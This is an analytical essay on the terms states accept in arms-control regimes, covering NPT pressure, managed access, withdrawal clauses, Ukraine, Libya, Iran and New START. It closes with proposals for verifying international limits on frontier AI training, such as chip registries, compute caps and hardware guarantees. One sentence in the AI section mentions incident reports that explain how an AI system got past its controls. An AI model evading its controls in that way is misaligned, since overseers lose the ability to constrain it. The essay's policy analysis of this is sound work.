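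A pressured agreement can still leave every party better off. Suppose two rivals each have z = 9, with c = 4 and d = 2 as before. Without a regime, both arm and each ends up at −4. If the sponsors bring both into the treaty with an inducement of 3, each ends up at 3. Neither would have renounced the weapon alone, so the pressure helps both escape an arms race that neither wanted.

If the rival instead stays out and arms, a state that joins gets −9 + 3, or −6, and one that refuses gets −4 − 2, which is also −6. Joining is no worse than refusing, but either way the state is 2 worse off than it would have been without the regime, which is the size of the sanction. A government under pressure to sign should therefore find out whether the sponsors are pressing its rival equally hard, and ask for that as a condition of signing.

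Pressure also lasts only as long as the sponsors are willing and able to apply it. Gibbons (2021) reports that cooperation between the nuclear powers has declined, especially since Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and expects the regime to become harder to lead as power spreads among more states. The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, argued in January 2026 that the growing arms race among the nuclear powers was pushing other states to seek the bomb and weakening the tools for stopping them. If that is right, an estimate of P based on the 1990s, when the United States had few rivals, would be too high today.

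## Negotiating entry terms, guarantees and exit

A government that expects to lose by refusing a regime can still bargain over the terms. It may ask to hide secrets during inspections, to have a neighbour do some of the inspecting, to be exempt from certain rules, to commit only for a fixed period, or to leave if circumstances change. Each term reduces one of the costs in the inequality for joining (O, A or X). But a rival usually gets the same terms, and offers less reassurance if it can hide more or leave more easily. The security that membership provides, S(in), therefore falls as well.

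### Managed access

Managed access lets a host protect unrelated secrets during an inspection, and the Chemical Weapons Convention has some of the most detailed rules for it. During a challenge inspection, the host may remove papers, shroud equipment, log off computers and allow samples to be tested only for listed chemicals. On a large site, it may limit the number of buildings inspectors can enter but let them choose which ones. If it withholds anything, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' doubts another way.

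The loss of assurance depends on how easily a state could hide the banned work. Suppose a site has 50 similar buildings and inspectors may enter any ten. If one building contains a banned laboratory, they have a 20% chance of finding it. If the work needs five buildings, they have about a 69% chance of entering at least one of them. In the earlier example of a monitored deal, inspectors needed an 11% chance of catching a state that arms slowly and a 57% chance of catching one that arms quickly. If the work fits in one building, access to ten buildings is enough for the slow state, but the fast state would have to open 29. These figures assume that inspectors recognise a banned laboratory when they enter it, which is less certain if the host has covered the equipment.

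Managed access works best when inspectors have a narrow question to answer. A test can show whether a sample contains a nerve agent without revealing what else the factory makes, much as the X-ray scanner at Votkinsk measured one missile stage through a closed canister. Managed access helps less when inspectors need to know what a whole site is for, because the host can claim that almost anything is irrelevant to the inspection.

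### American conditions on the Chemical Weapons Convention

Some governments attach their own conditions to joining. On 24 April 1997, five days before the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force, the US Senate voted 74 to 26 to approve ratification, subject to 28 conditions. In *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Clinton (1997) welcomed the vote and promised to implement the conditions.

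Several of these conditions limit what inspectors can do in the United States. According to Voteview's *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 51*, one requires the government to get a criminal search warrant, based on probable cause, before a challenge inspection if the site's owner does not consent. A routine inspection without consent needs only an administrative warrant. According to Vote Smart, another condition forbids sending samples abroad for analysis, and a third requires the head of American intelligence to approve any intelligence given to the convention's organisation. A 1998 law then allowed the president to refuse any inspection that might threaten national security.

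The warrant rule is the easiest to defend, since the convention lets a state take account of its constitutional limits on searches. But an accusing government may have learned of a suspicious site from a spy and not want to tell an American judge. The ban on exporting samples does more damage, because other members trust a result more when independent laboratories abroad have confirmed it. The president's power to refuse inspections directly contradicts the rule that no state may refuse a challenge inspection.

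Article XXII of the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids reservations to its articles. The US Senate called its terms "conditions", and Clinton's *Message to the Congress on the Chemical Weapons Convention* certifies that the administration told the other members that the Senate reserved the right to attach reservations despite the ban. The other members had little to gain by objecting, because the United States held one of the two largest stockpiles of chemical weapons and the convention would have been much weaker without it. The conditions reduced US exposure, but the United States still gave up its declared stockpile, which was its main concession, and finished destroying it in 2023.

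Nobody has tested the president's power, because no member has requested a challenge inspection. But if a rival copies the exemption, Washington can hardly object and would learn less about that rival. A small state probably could not get the same terms. As in Verdier's model, sponsors make private concessions to the states whose absence would harm the sponsors most.

Governments also make concessions at home to get an agreement approved. George Perkovich writes in *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* (Arbatova, Perkovich and van Hooft) that winning political support for arms control in the United States usually requires funding other weapons. In 1972 Senator Stuart Symington complained that the government was using the SALT talks to push Congress into heavy additional spending on arms. A state estimating the benefit of a rival's restraint should therefore subtract any new weapons the rival's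 government promised to get the treaty approved.

### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil chose to inspect each other's nuclear facilities. Both had built enrichment plants outside international safeguards and had long refused to join the NPT, which they considered unequal. They signed an agreement on peaceful nuclear cooperation in 1980, while both had military governments, and moved faster after civilians took over. According to the NTI, an American nuclear-risk organisation, a Brazilian delegation visited Argentina's enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in 1987, and Argentines visited Brazil's centrifuge plant at Aramar the following year. Each government had seen one of the other's most sensitive plants before either had a legal right to inspect.

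In July 1991, Argentina and Brazil agreed not to test, make or acquire any nuclear explosive device, and set up a joint agency to check compliance, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The agency, known as ABACC from its name in Portuguese and Spanish, sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. In December 1991, the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA signed an agreement that put all nuclear material in both countries under safeguards. It took effect in 1994.

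This order made joining easier. Both countries accepted the same duties, and each got what it most wanted, a close view of its neighbour. They gave up "peaceful" nuclear explosions but kept the right to develop nuclear propulsion, which mattered to Brazil because its navy wanted a nuclear-powered submarine. By the time Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, they had already accepted most of what it would require. ABACC has outlasted many changes of government, and its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes a full schedule of meetings with both governments and the IAEA, as well as training for inspectors from both countries.

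Two neighbours might agree to overlook something that neither wants outsiders to see, so other countries rely on the IAEA's part in the arrangement. The limits of that part became clear in 2004, as Brazil prepared to start a commercial enrichment plant at Resende. Brazil put screens around the centrifuges and said it was protecting its technology from industrial spies, but some outside experts suspected that it wanted to hide where the design had come from. After months of talks, the IAEA accepted a compromise in which most of the screens stayed up but inspectors could see the pipes and valves around the machines. The plant opened in 2006.

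Inspectors can check for diversion at an enrichment plant without seeing all of the centrifuges. If 1,000 kilograms of uranium go in and 100 come out as enriched fuel, roughly 900 should come out as waste, and any shortfall needs explaining. Inspectors also have to make sure that no hidden pipe leads elsewhere, which is why they wanted to see the connections. The screens concealed how well the machines worked, and so how quickly Brazil could make material for a bomb if it left the treaty. The compromise therefore gave other countries good assurance that Brazil was complying at the time, but less assurance about how much warning they would have if it left.

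Brazil has also refused an Additional Protocol. Its 2008 defence strategy ruled out further restrictions until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament, and its officials have worried about exposing the submarine programme. The refusal could have stopped Brazil from buying enrichment technology when the Nuclear Suppliers Group made a protocol a general condition of sale. But according to the Cyber Policy Portal, the group has recognised the four-party agreement as politically equivalent to a protocol since June 2011. This let Argentina and Brazil avoid the protocol's wider declarations and visits, which the agreement doesn't include.

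Few other states could copy the arrangement. It suits two neighbours that mainly fear each other, have programmes of similar size and want to stop them at about the same time. It would not have helped Sweden, whose main threat was a superpower.

### Agreements with an end date

A fixed term limits how long a state is bound by a bad bargain. Italy and West Germany wanted one for the NPT because they feared that NATO might dissolve, wanted to keep open the possibility of a joint European nuclear force, and did not want to renounce nuclear weapons forever while others kept theirs (Nielsen and Simpson, 2004, *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History*). The treaty's first term ran for 25 years.

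Until 1995, members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons could threaten to let the treaty lapse if the nuclear powers didn't disarm. They gave up that threat when they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely, in return for promises of stronger reviews and further disarmament. Since then, a dissatisfied member has had little leverage other than the option to leave.

An end date also weakens deterrence against cheating, because a state near the end of an agreement has less to lose. If compliance brings a state a benefit of 1 each year and it discounts the future by 5% a year, the remaining benefits are worth about 7.6 with ten years left but 0.95 with one year left. Losing those benefits therefore becomes a smaller penalty as the end date approaches, unless both sides expect to renew.

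New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in 2026. It came into force in 2011 for ten years and allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. In 2021 the two governments extended it for five years, the longest extension it allowed. Inspections and data exchanges stopped after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) dates the breakdown to 2023, though both sides said they still observed the numerical limits.

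In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for longer. The Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026) reports that Donald Trump declined, calling the treaty badly negotiated and accusing Russia of violating it. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Thomas DiNanno, the American official responsible for arms control, argued that a treaty with only one other nuclear power no longer made sense, since it left out China's growing arsenal and Russia's shorter-range weapons. China has refused to take part until the United States and Russia make deep cuts.

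Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they talked. When the six months were up, the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making new offers. A fixed term made New START easier to accept in 2011, and it also let the treaty end without either government having to withdraw, give notice or explain itself.

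### Leaving under Article X

Article X allows a member to withdraw from the NPT if it considers that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject endanger its supreme interests. The member must give three months' notice to all the other members and the UN Security Council, and state what those events are.

The negotiators based the withdrawal clause of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which didn't require a state to give its reasons or notify the Security Council. According to Nielsen and Simpson, the Soviet Union thought every state had a sovereign right to leave with or without such a clause, while the United States argued that the Senate would not ratify the treaty without one. Egypt wanted to allow withdrawal only if another state broke the treaty or supplied someone with nuclear weapons. Nigeria wanted to let a member leave if a neighbour's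 refusal to join upset the regional balance. Romania objected to giving reasons at all. The final wording lets the departing state judge for itself, and Nielsen and Simpson conclude that the Security Council may assess its reasons but not veto its departure.

Bunn and Timerbaev, an American and a Soviet negotiator of the treaty, read the withdrawal clause more strictly. In *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (2005), they argue that the right is qualified and that the Security Council can act if a withdrawal threatens peace. Bunn and Rhinelander make a similar case in *The Right to Withdraw from the NPT* (2005). The American government took the opposite position at that year's review conference, describing withdrawal as a sovereign right.

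North Korea is the only state that has used the withdrawal clause of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it joined in 1985. In the early 1990s, IAEA inspectors found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared, and they asked to see more sites. North Korea refused and gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993, complaining of a US–South Korean military exercise and of bias among the inspectors. One day before the notice would have taken effect, it suspended the withdrawal. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors.

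That arrangement collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and the oil shipments stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, since it had served all but one day of its notice ten years earlier. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

Bunn and Timerbaev think that neither of North Korea's original reasons for withdrawing met the treaty's standard. The military exercise was routine, and the United States had removed its nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991. But the Security Council did nothing to stop the withdrawal in 1993 or 2003, mainly because China preferred negotiations and could veto anything stronger. The treaty's members have never settled whether North Korea legally left. The Council imposed sanctions only after the 2006 nuclear test, so withdrawal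 alone brought no Council penalty.

An easy exit makes joining a regime less risky for a state, but it also weakens the regime. Suppose membership would be worth 3 to a state, except that there is a 20% chance that it will one day badly need the weapon it gives up by joining. If it could never leave, it would then lose 20, so joining would be worth 3 − 4, or −1. With an exit clause, it might lose only 5 from starting late, and joining would be worth 2. But its rival could use the clause too. If the clause makes the rival 10 percentage points more likely to leave, and the state would lose 12 if that happened, the value of joining falls to 0.8. At 20 points it falls to −0.4. In this example, the state should accept an exit clause if it adds less than about 17 points to the chance that its rival leaves.

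The notice period matters most when a weapon takes a long time to build. A rival that needs two years to build one after leaving gives its neighbours 27 months to respond, including the notice period. If the rival already has enrichment plants and a stock of enriched uranium, it may need less than three months, and the notice adds little. Article IV protects peaceful nuclear plants, so a member can get close to a bomb legally and then leave. In 2009 the Security Council tried to make this harder by affirming that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving, and by encouraging suppliers to demand the return of equipment they had sold. Neither step prevents a withdrawal, but suppliers can write the return requirement into their contracts.

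Powerful states also use exit clauses. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under a similar clause, although Perkovich notes that Russia was complying. He thinks Russia has tended to cheat on agreements and the United States to withdraw from them. Withdrawal at least gives the other side notice, but a state that has destroyed its weapons by then may not be able to respond quickly.

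### How long promised benefits last

Benefits can also end while the treaty stays in force. A permanent benefit of 1 a year is worth 20 to a state that discounts the future by 5% a year. If there is a 10% chance each year that the other side stops providing it, the benefit is worth only about 6.9. Treating this uncertain benefit as permanent overstates its value nearly threefold.

The danger is greatest when a state gives up something it cannot recover in exchange for promises about how other governments will behave. The table compares three states that accepted limits and later came under attack.

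| State | What others offered | What was legally binding | Did it have a usable weapon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 1994 | Respect for its borders, reactor fuel, money for dismantling | Its NPT duties and the general ban on aggression; lawyers dispute the status of the memorandum | It had warheads but could not launch them |
| Libya, 2003 | An end to sanctions and isolation | Its existing NPT duties; the offers were political | No, only parts and designs |
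| Iran, 2015 | Relief from sanctions | Its NPT and safeguards duties; the nuclear deal was mainly political | No, and its store of 60% enriched uranium came later |

### Ukraine and the Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads were on Ukrainian soil. Ukraine agreed to send them to Russia for dismantling, and in return received fuel for its power reactors and American money to help destroy the missile silos. It joined the NPT on 5 December 1994. Russia, Britain and the United States signed a memorandum in Budapest the same day, promising to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force or economic pressure against it. They also promised to consult if questions arose about these commitments, and to go to the Security Council if Ukraine became the victim of aggression involving nuclear weapons.

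American negotiators insisted on the word "assurances" in the 1994 Budapest Memorandum with Ukraine because "guarantees" would have suggested a duty to fight, as in NATO. The memorandum contained no penalty for breaking it. Russia's promise not to attack Ukraine repeated what the United Nations Charter already required, and Russia could veto any action by the Security Council. When Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched its full-scale invasion in 2022, Britain and the United States imposed sanctions and sent weapons, but not troops.

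When Ukraine gave up the warheads, a decision many Ukrainians now regret, it lost the chance of a deterrent. That chance was worth something, though less than a working arsenal. Moscow held the launch codes, and Ukraine had no plant for making or servicing warheads. Its engineers had built some of the missiles and could perhaps have replaced the controls in a year or two, but the economy was collapsing and both Washington and Moscow were pressing Ukraine to disarm. Russia might also have attacked before the engineers finished.

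The fuel and the money arrived because the other governments could deliver them within a few years, while Ukraine was still sending warheads away. The promise to respect its borders had to hold for decades after the last warhead left in 1996. A state in Ukraine's position could ask for more help that can be delivered while it is disarming, such as training and weapons for conventional defence. It should put little value on a pledge from the country it fears unless someone else has agreed to enforce it.

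### Libya after 2003

In December 2003, after secret talks with Britain and the United States, Muammar Gaddafi announced that Libya would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Libya had been violating the NPT, which it joined in 1975. It had bought centrifuge parts and a bomb design from the network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, but was probably years from being able to make a weapon.

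Libya did benefit economically. The United States lifted most of its trade sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006, and Western oil companies returned. Nobody had signed a promise to defend Gaddafi or leave him in power, though he may have taken better relations to mean that the United States no longer wanted to overthrow him. In 2011, when he used force against an uprising, the Security Council authorised military action to protect civilians. NATO bombed his forces, and rebels killed him that October.

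North Korea's foreign ministry concluded that Libya had been tricked into disarming. That overstates what Gaddafi gave up, because it isn't clear that he would have had a bomb by 2011, or that a bomb would have saved him from his own people. The case matters more as an example of how a bargain can make a country richer and still leave its leader vulnerable to overthrow. A leader who fears this may refuse terms that would be good for the country.

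### Iran since the strikes of June 2025

Iran joined the NPT in 1970. In the 2015 nuclear deal, it limited its enrichment and accepted closer monitoring in return for sanctions relief. The relief began in January 2016, but the United States left the deal in May 2018 and reimposed its sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) cites the IAEA's estimate that this could be enough for up to ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

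On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The same day, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors planned to visit the next day. Israel attacked Iran before the visit could take place, and the United States bombed the main nuclear sites later that month. Iranian officials argue that the board's finding gave Israel political cover.

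Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July and reached a preliminary understanding with it in Cairo in September, but European governments still brought back United Nations sanctions. Newsmax's *Iran Backs Out of Deal Allowing Nuclear Inspections* (2025) reports that in November the IAEA's board demanded full information and access, and Iran declared the Cairo understanding void. It adds that there had been no inspections since June. But according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Ядерные объекты Ирана посетили инспекторы МАГАТЭ*, Iran's foreign ministry said that inspectors had visited several sites earlier that month, including a research reactor in Tehran, but not the bombed sites.

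A larger war began on 28 February 2026, when American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Since then, inspectors have been able to visit only the Bushehr power station. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* describes a November report in which the agency said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted material. This doesn't show that Iran is building a bomb. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October that the agency had seen no attempt to repair the damaged plants.

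On 15 November an Iranian deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, refused access to those plants until the war ended for good and Iran's conditions were met. He suspected the request was meant to show how well American weapons had worked. This is an unusually direct case of the transparency-security trade-off. A report on what survived could help an attacker choose targets, but that risk would also be a convenient excuse for hiding the uranium.

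Later that month Iran, Russia and China said that full inspections depended on an end to the attacks and credible guarantees against new ones. The next day the United States, Britain, France and Germany insisted that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement on its own. Israel National News reports both statements in *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*.

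Some will conclude from this history that membership and inspection don't protect a state, and that Iran should have built a bomb as North Korea did. Others will point out that Iran was attacked after it had stockpiled material that few civilian programmes need, and that a state with no such stockpile would have been a less likely target. The case can't settle the argument, because North Korea had advantages that Iran lacked, including artillery within range of Seoul and a Chinese ally on its border. But Iran's position just short of a weapon seems to have been especially dangerous, because it alarmed its enemies without deterring them.

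Iran has not withdrawn from the NPT. By staying in while refusing access, it avoids giving notice and reasons under Article X and keeps the diplomatic support of Russia and China. Other members therefore face some of the effects of a withdrawal without advance notice.

### Signs that a bargain is failing

Membership numbers are a late and unreliable sign that a regime is weakening. *Durable institution under fire?* attributes the NPT's success to wide membership, the ability to adapt, enforcement and fairness. Only one state has announced its withdrawal, but the other three conditions can weaken while nearly all members stay.

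Monitoring often stops before the limits do. Russia and the United States claimed to observe New START's limits for about three years after they stopped exchanging data. By November 2026, inspectors had been unable to track Iran's enriched uranium for about 18 months. An assessor should lower the estimated chance of detecting cheating as soon as inspections stop, without waiting for proof of a violation.

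The loss of agreed language is a weaker sign. The NPT's review conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, as the previous two had. In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) blames a deadlock over Iran and thinks such conferences shouldn't focus on regional disputes. In *The fault lines that persist six months on*, Khotcholava (2026) still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses six months later. The treaty stays in force whether or not its members agree on a document, and it survived similar failures in 1980, 1990 and 2005.

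According to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), negotiators hoping for agreement removed a reference to Iran's non-compliance, expressions of concern about North Korea's nuclear programme, and a direct call for talks on a successor to New START. Members that can't agree to name a violation are unlikely to act together to punish it. The split over Iran also suggests that joint enforcement is unlikely, because the NPT has depended on its most powerful members opposing nuclear weapons even for their friends.

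A change in the balance of power can give a state that accepted an agreement's terms a reason to leave or cheat. Perkovich suggests that Russia may have come to see the 1987 missile treaty, which it later broke, in this way. American complaints about China's absence from New START reflect a similar change. When a government begins to call an old agreement unfair because of a third country, its partners should ask whether they can adjust the terms before it leaves.

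Domestic politics can give earlier warning that a deal's benefits may end. If the benefits depend on one government's decisions and the main opposition party has promised to reverse those decisions, the recipient state should expect the benefits to last until about the next change of government. It can reduce the risk by spreading its own concessions over the same period, so that it still has something to withhold if the benefits stop.

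## What limits on AI would require a state to give up or open

An AI agreement could require a state to give up some options, authority and secrecy, as earlier regimes did, but in different proportions. Most proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. They usually aim to control compute, the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run these systems. They focus on training, in which thousands of chips work together for months to set the billions of numbers, called weights, that make up a model. Running the finished model takes far fewer chips, and anyone who obtains the weights can do it.

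No binding international limit on frontier AI training exists yet. The requirements below therefore come from proposals, and a negotiated agreement could differ substantially.

### Five kinds of agreement

Incident reporting requires a state to give up the least. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that the channel has no verification or enforcement and does not restrict either side's development. A state that reports candidly still gives up some secrecy, because explaining how an AI system got past its controls reveals to a rival which safeguards failed and perhaps how to defeat them.

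Common testing before release would require a state to give up more. In June 2026 an American executive order called for a framework under which developers give the US government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) says the White House intends to keep the framework secret. An international version would need tests whose results other governments trusted. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes an American review agency that could eventually recognise allies' results and have its own recognised. Other governments would then see the results but not the model. A shared testing centre would give them the unreleased model itself. Some of the tests might also contain secrets, since testing whether a model can help make a nerve agent requires knowledge of nerve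 agents.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a registry that would give each advanced chip a unique identity, with random audits of who holds it. States could import such chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. Exporters would give up sales, as members of the supplier groups do. Importers would have to accept the audits and regulate their own companies to the agency's satisfaction.

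A cap on training compute would limit how many calculations a developer may use to train a model. Belfield (2024) treats 10²⁶ operations as the emerging threshold for extra scrutiny. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly the rate of a 2023 data-centre chip, would take almost 8,000 years to reach that threshold, while 30,000 of them would take just over three months. A developer evading the cap could use 3,000 chips for more than two and a half years, which would be harder to notice, but the model might be out of date by the time it was finished.

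In an October 2026 Nautilus article, *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the Berkeley professors William Fithian and Wesley Holliday propose a pause of perhaps ten years, during which factories would make only chips that can run existing models but are impractical for training new ones. Inspectors could then concentrate on a few factories. But data centres already hold many chips that can train models, and the parties would have to agree on what to do with those.

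An international monopoly would put the most advanced AI development in one body and bar everyone else from doing it, much as the Baruch Plan would have done for atomic energy. A state would give up its own frontier programme and in return get a vote in that body, or perhaps only a promise of access.

| Agreement | What a state forgoes | Who decides | What others may see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Silence about serious failures | Each government | Whatever it reports |
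| Common testing | Release on its own schedule | National testers or a shared body | Test results, or the unreleased model |
| Chip registration and export rules | Some chip sales, or unobserved ownership | Exporters, or an agency that certifies buyers | The number and location of chips |
| Training cap with inspection | Models that need more compute than the cap allows | The parties, or an inspectorate | Data centres and records of their use |
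| International monopoly | A national frontier programme | The international body | Chip supplies and any large cluster outside the body |

### Nonproliferation, verified limits or monopoly

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) compares three ways of governing military competition in AI. It classifies regimes by who enforces them and by whether they act on the development, spread or use of a technology.

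The nonproliferation option, called NPT+, would keep advanced AI within a small club of states. The members would agree on norms for using it and share some of the benefits with everyone else, for example by letting outsiders use models over the internet without giving them the weights. This needs relatively little inspection, because tracking goods that cross borders is easier than checking what a state does with them at home. Powerful states also find the option attractive because it preserves their lead.

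NPT+ does little about dangerous competition inside the club. Emery-Xu and colleagues think NPT+ would be enough only if the reward for taking risks levelled off, as it did with nuclear weapons. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after a surprise attack, another hundred warheads added little, and they could agree to limits. Nobody knows whether AI will reach a similar point. NPT+ would also be hard to sustain if advanced AI needed the same chips as the rest of the economy.

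Verified limits would restrain the leaders too, and would cover dangers that arise during development. But a state would want to know how soon it would detect cheating, how soon a cheater could gain an advantage, and whether anyone could stop the cheater in between. It would also want to know what position it would be in if the regime collapsed, and how to make the transition to the regime without falling behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that a cap might keep several rivals close together at the frontier, which could tempt more of them to cheat.

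A monopoly might need less intrusive monitoring than a cap. Inspectors would only have to make sure that nobody outside the body had enough chips, rather than distinguish permitted from forbidden training in each data centre. The danger is that one state or the body's own staff might take control of the monopoly. The paper suggests placing its data centres where any major power could destroy them. This unusual safeguard would also expose the project to a reckless government.

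Emery-Xu and colleagues consider NPT+ the most feasible option but think it is too early to tell which would work best. NPT+ would mainly reduce the sovereignty of states outside the club, while verified limits would require the leading states to give up more. A monopoly would require any state with a frontier programme to give it up.

### The missing precedent

Emery-Xu and colleagues also find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They argue that the Biological Weapons Convention doesn't count because nuclear weapons already served the same purpose better. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit when few people thought them useful there. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences that barely worked, and the United States left it once those defences looked more promising.

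The paper's appendix lists arms control treaties since 1868, and some of them are useful tests of the claim. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles fits it, because both superpowers kept missiles on aircraft, ships and submarines, as well as longer-range missiles on land. The Chemical Weapons Convention also fits, because its most powerful members had nuclear weapons and increasingly accurate conventional weapons.

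The Washington naval treaty of 1922 is a stronger counterexample. Most admirals still saw the battleship as the decisive weapon at sea, and neither aircraft nor submarines could yet replace it. But the treaty capped the great powers' fleets, stopped most new battleship construction for ten years, and limited the size and guns of later ships. A defender of the claim could reply that the treaty restricted a mature weapon and left the number of cruisers open, so the navies built more of those. The treaty also ended in 1936, after Japan gave notice that it would leave. Still, five major powers accepted a real limit on their most important naval weapon.

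The claim therefore seems right for bans on a whole technology but too strong for numerical caps. It is also hard to refute, because one can usually find something that replaced a weapon states gave up. The lack of a precedent is weak evidence, since so few technologies have been both powerful and irreplaceable. A cap on training compute would resemble the naval treaty more than a ban would, since each side would keep its existing models and could still improve them. But the cap would probably be harder to verify, because foreigners could watch battleships being built in dockyards.

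The paper's claim that major powers have been unwilling to allow invasive monitoring is too broad. Soviet and American inspectors lived beside each other's missile plants. The appendix lists New START as relying on satellites and other remote monitoring, but the treaty also allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year.

### What inspectors could check

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Hardware is probably the most promising place to start. Inspectors can count chips as they leave a factory and later check that they are where the registry lists them. Large data centres and their power supplies are hard to hide. Thirty thousand of the chips in the earlier example, with their servers and cooling, would draw about 40 megawatts,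 roughly as much as 30,000 American homes. Power use shows how heavily a site's chips are being used, but it is poor evidence of whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China declare every training run above a set size in advance. National laws would require laboratories and cloud companies to keep tamper-evident records. A joint secretariat would compare these with the chip inventories and request managed access if they didn't match. The agreement would be weaker than a cap, because each side could train whatever it liked as long as it declared large runs in advance.

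The secretariat could account for computing time much as the IAEA accounts for uranium. A site with 100,000 registered chips provides 216 million chip-hours over 90 days, and a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million. If the records left 5% of the site's time unexplained, or about 11 million chip-hours, the gap would be too small to hide such a run, but a 40% gap would be large enough. A state with seven such sites could hide a run within 5% gaps if it could split the run among them.

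Belfield describes a less revealing check, in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about its task.

These accounts don't cover chips that never entered the registry. A state could smuggle them in, make them secretly or take them from older stocks, so outsiders would still need intelligence agencies to look for hidden sites. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, recommend that the United States speed up work on verification technology before there is any agreement to verify. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, similarly urges technical preparation even if a political opening seems unlikely, and proposes an exchange among verification experts. Neither step commits a government to a limit, so both require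 giving up little sovereignty.

### What checking could expose

An AI inspection could give away more than a nuclear one. A visit to an enrichment plant may teach an inspector how a centrifuge works, but an inspector who copies a model's weights has the product itself, and the owner may never notice. Few inspection tasks require the weights, however, so negotiators could rule out access to them on most visits.

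Training methods are harder to protect. Records of how many chips worked together, for how long and with what interruptions could help a rival work out how a developer gets good results from limited compute. The same data centre may also run military or intelligence work. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that, unlike missiles, which still work after an inspector has counted them, cyber weapons lose most of their value once a rival knows about them.

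| Method | What it can show | What it can miss | What it may expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | How many chips a state holds, and where | Chips made or smuggled secretly | The scale and location of military computing |
| Satellites and power data | Large sites, and how hard they are working | The purpose of the work | Little that rivals can't already see |
| Usage records | Whether declared work accounts for the chips' time | Unregistered sites | Training methods and schedules |
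| Data centre visits | Whether the chips match the records | Work moved before the visit | Security arrangements and other users' work |
| Model tests | Many of the model's abilities | Abilities that the testers fail to draw out | Unreleased capabilities |

Daley applies Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security to this problem and argues that AI makes it worse. Better analytical tools could help inspectors spot an undeclared run in a laboratory's records, but the same records also help them infer the laboratory's secrets. If the laboratory obscures details in the records, some doubt remains, and domestic opponents of the agreement can cite it to demand more access.

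In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and each number reflected how much doubt a government would tolerate rather than a technical calculation. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspectors. An AI agreement might likewise cover large declared training runs and leave out military data centres. States would have to reveal less, but a government mainly worried about military AI would gain little.

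### Guarantees built into chips

Engineers may be able to reduce this exposure by building compliance checks into the hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a small security processor housed with each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. The processor could prove to outsiders that the chip had followed a rule without revealing what else it had computed, and could also block forbidden tasks.

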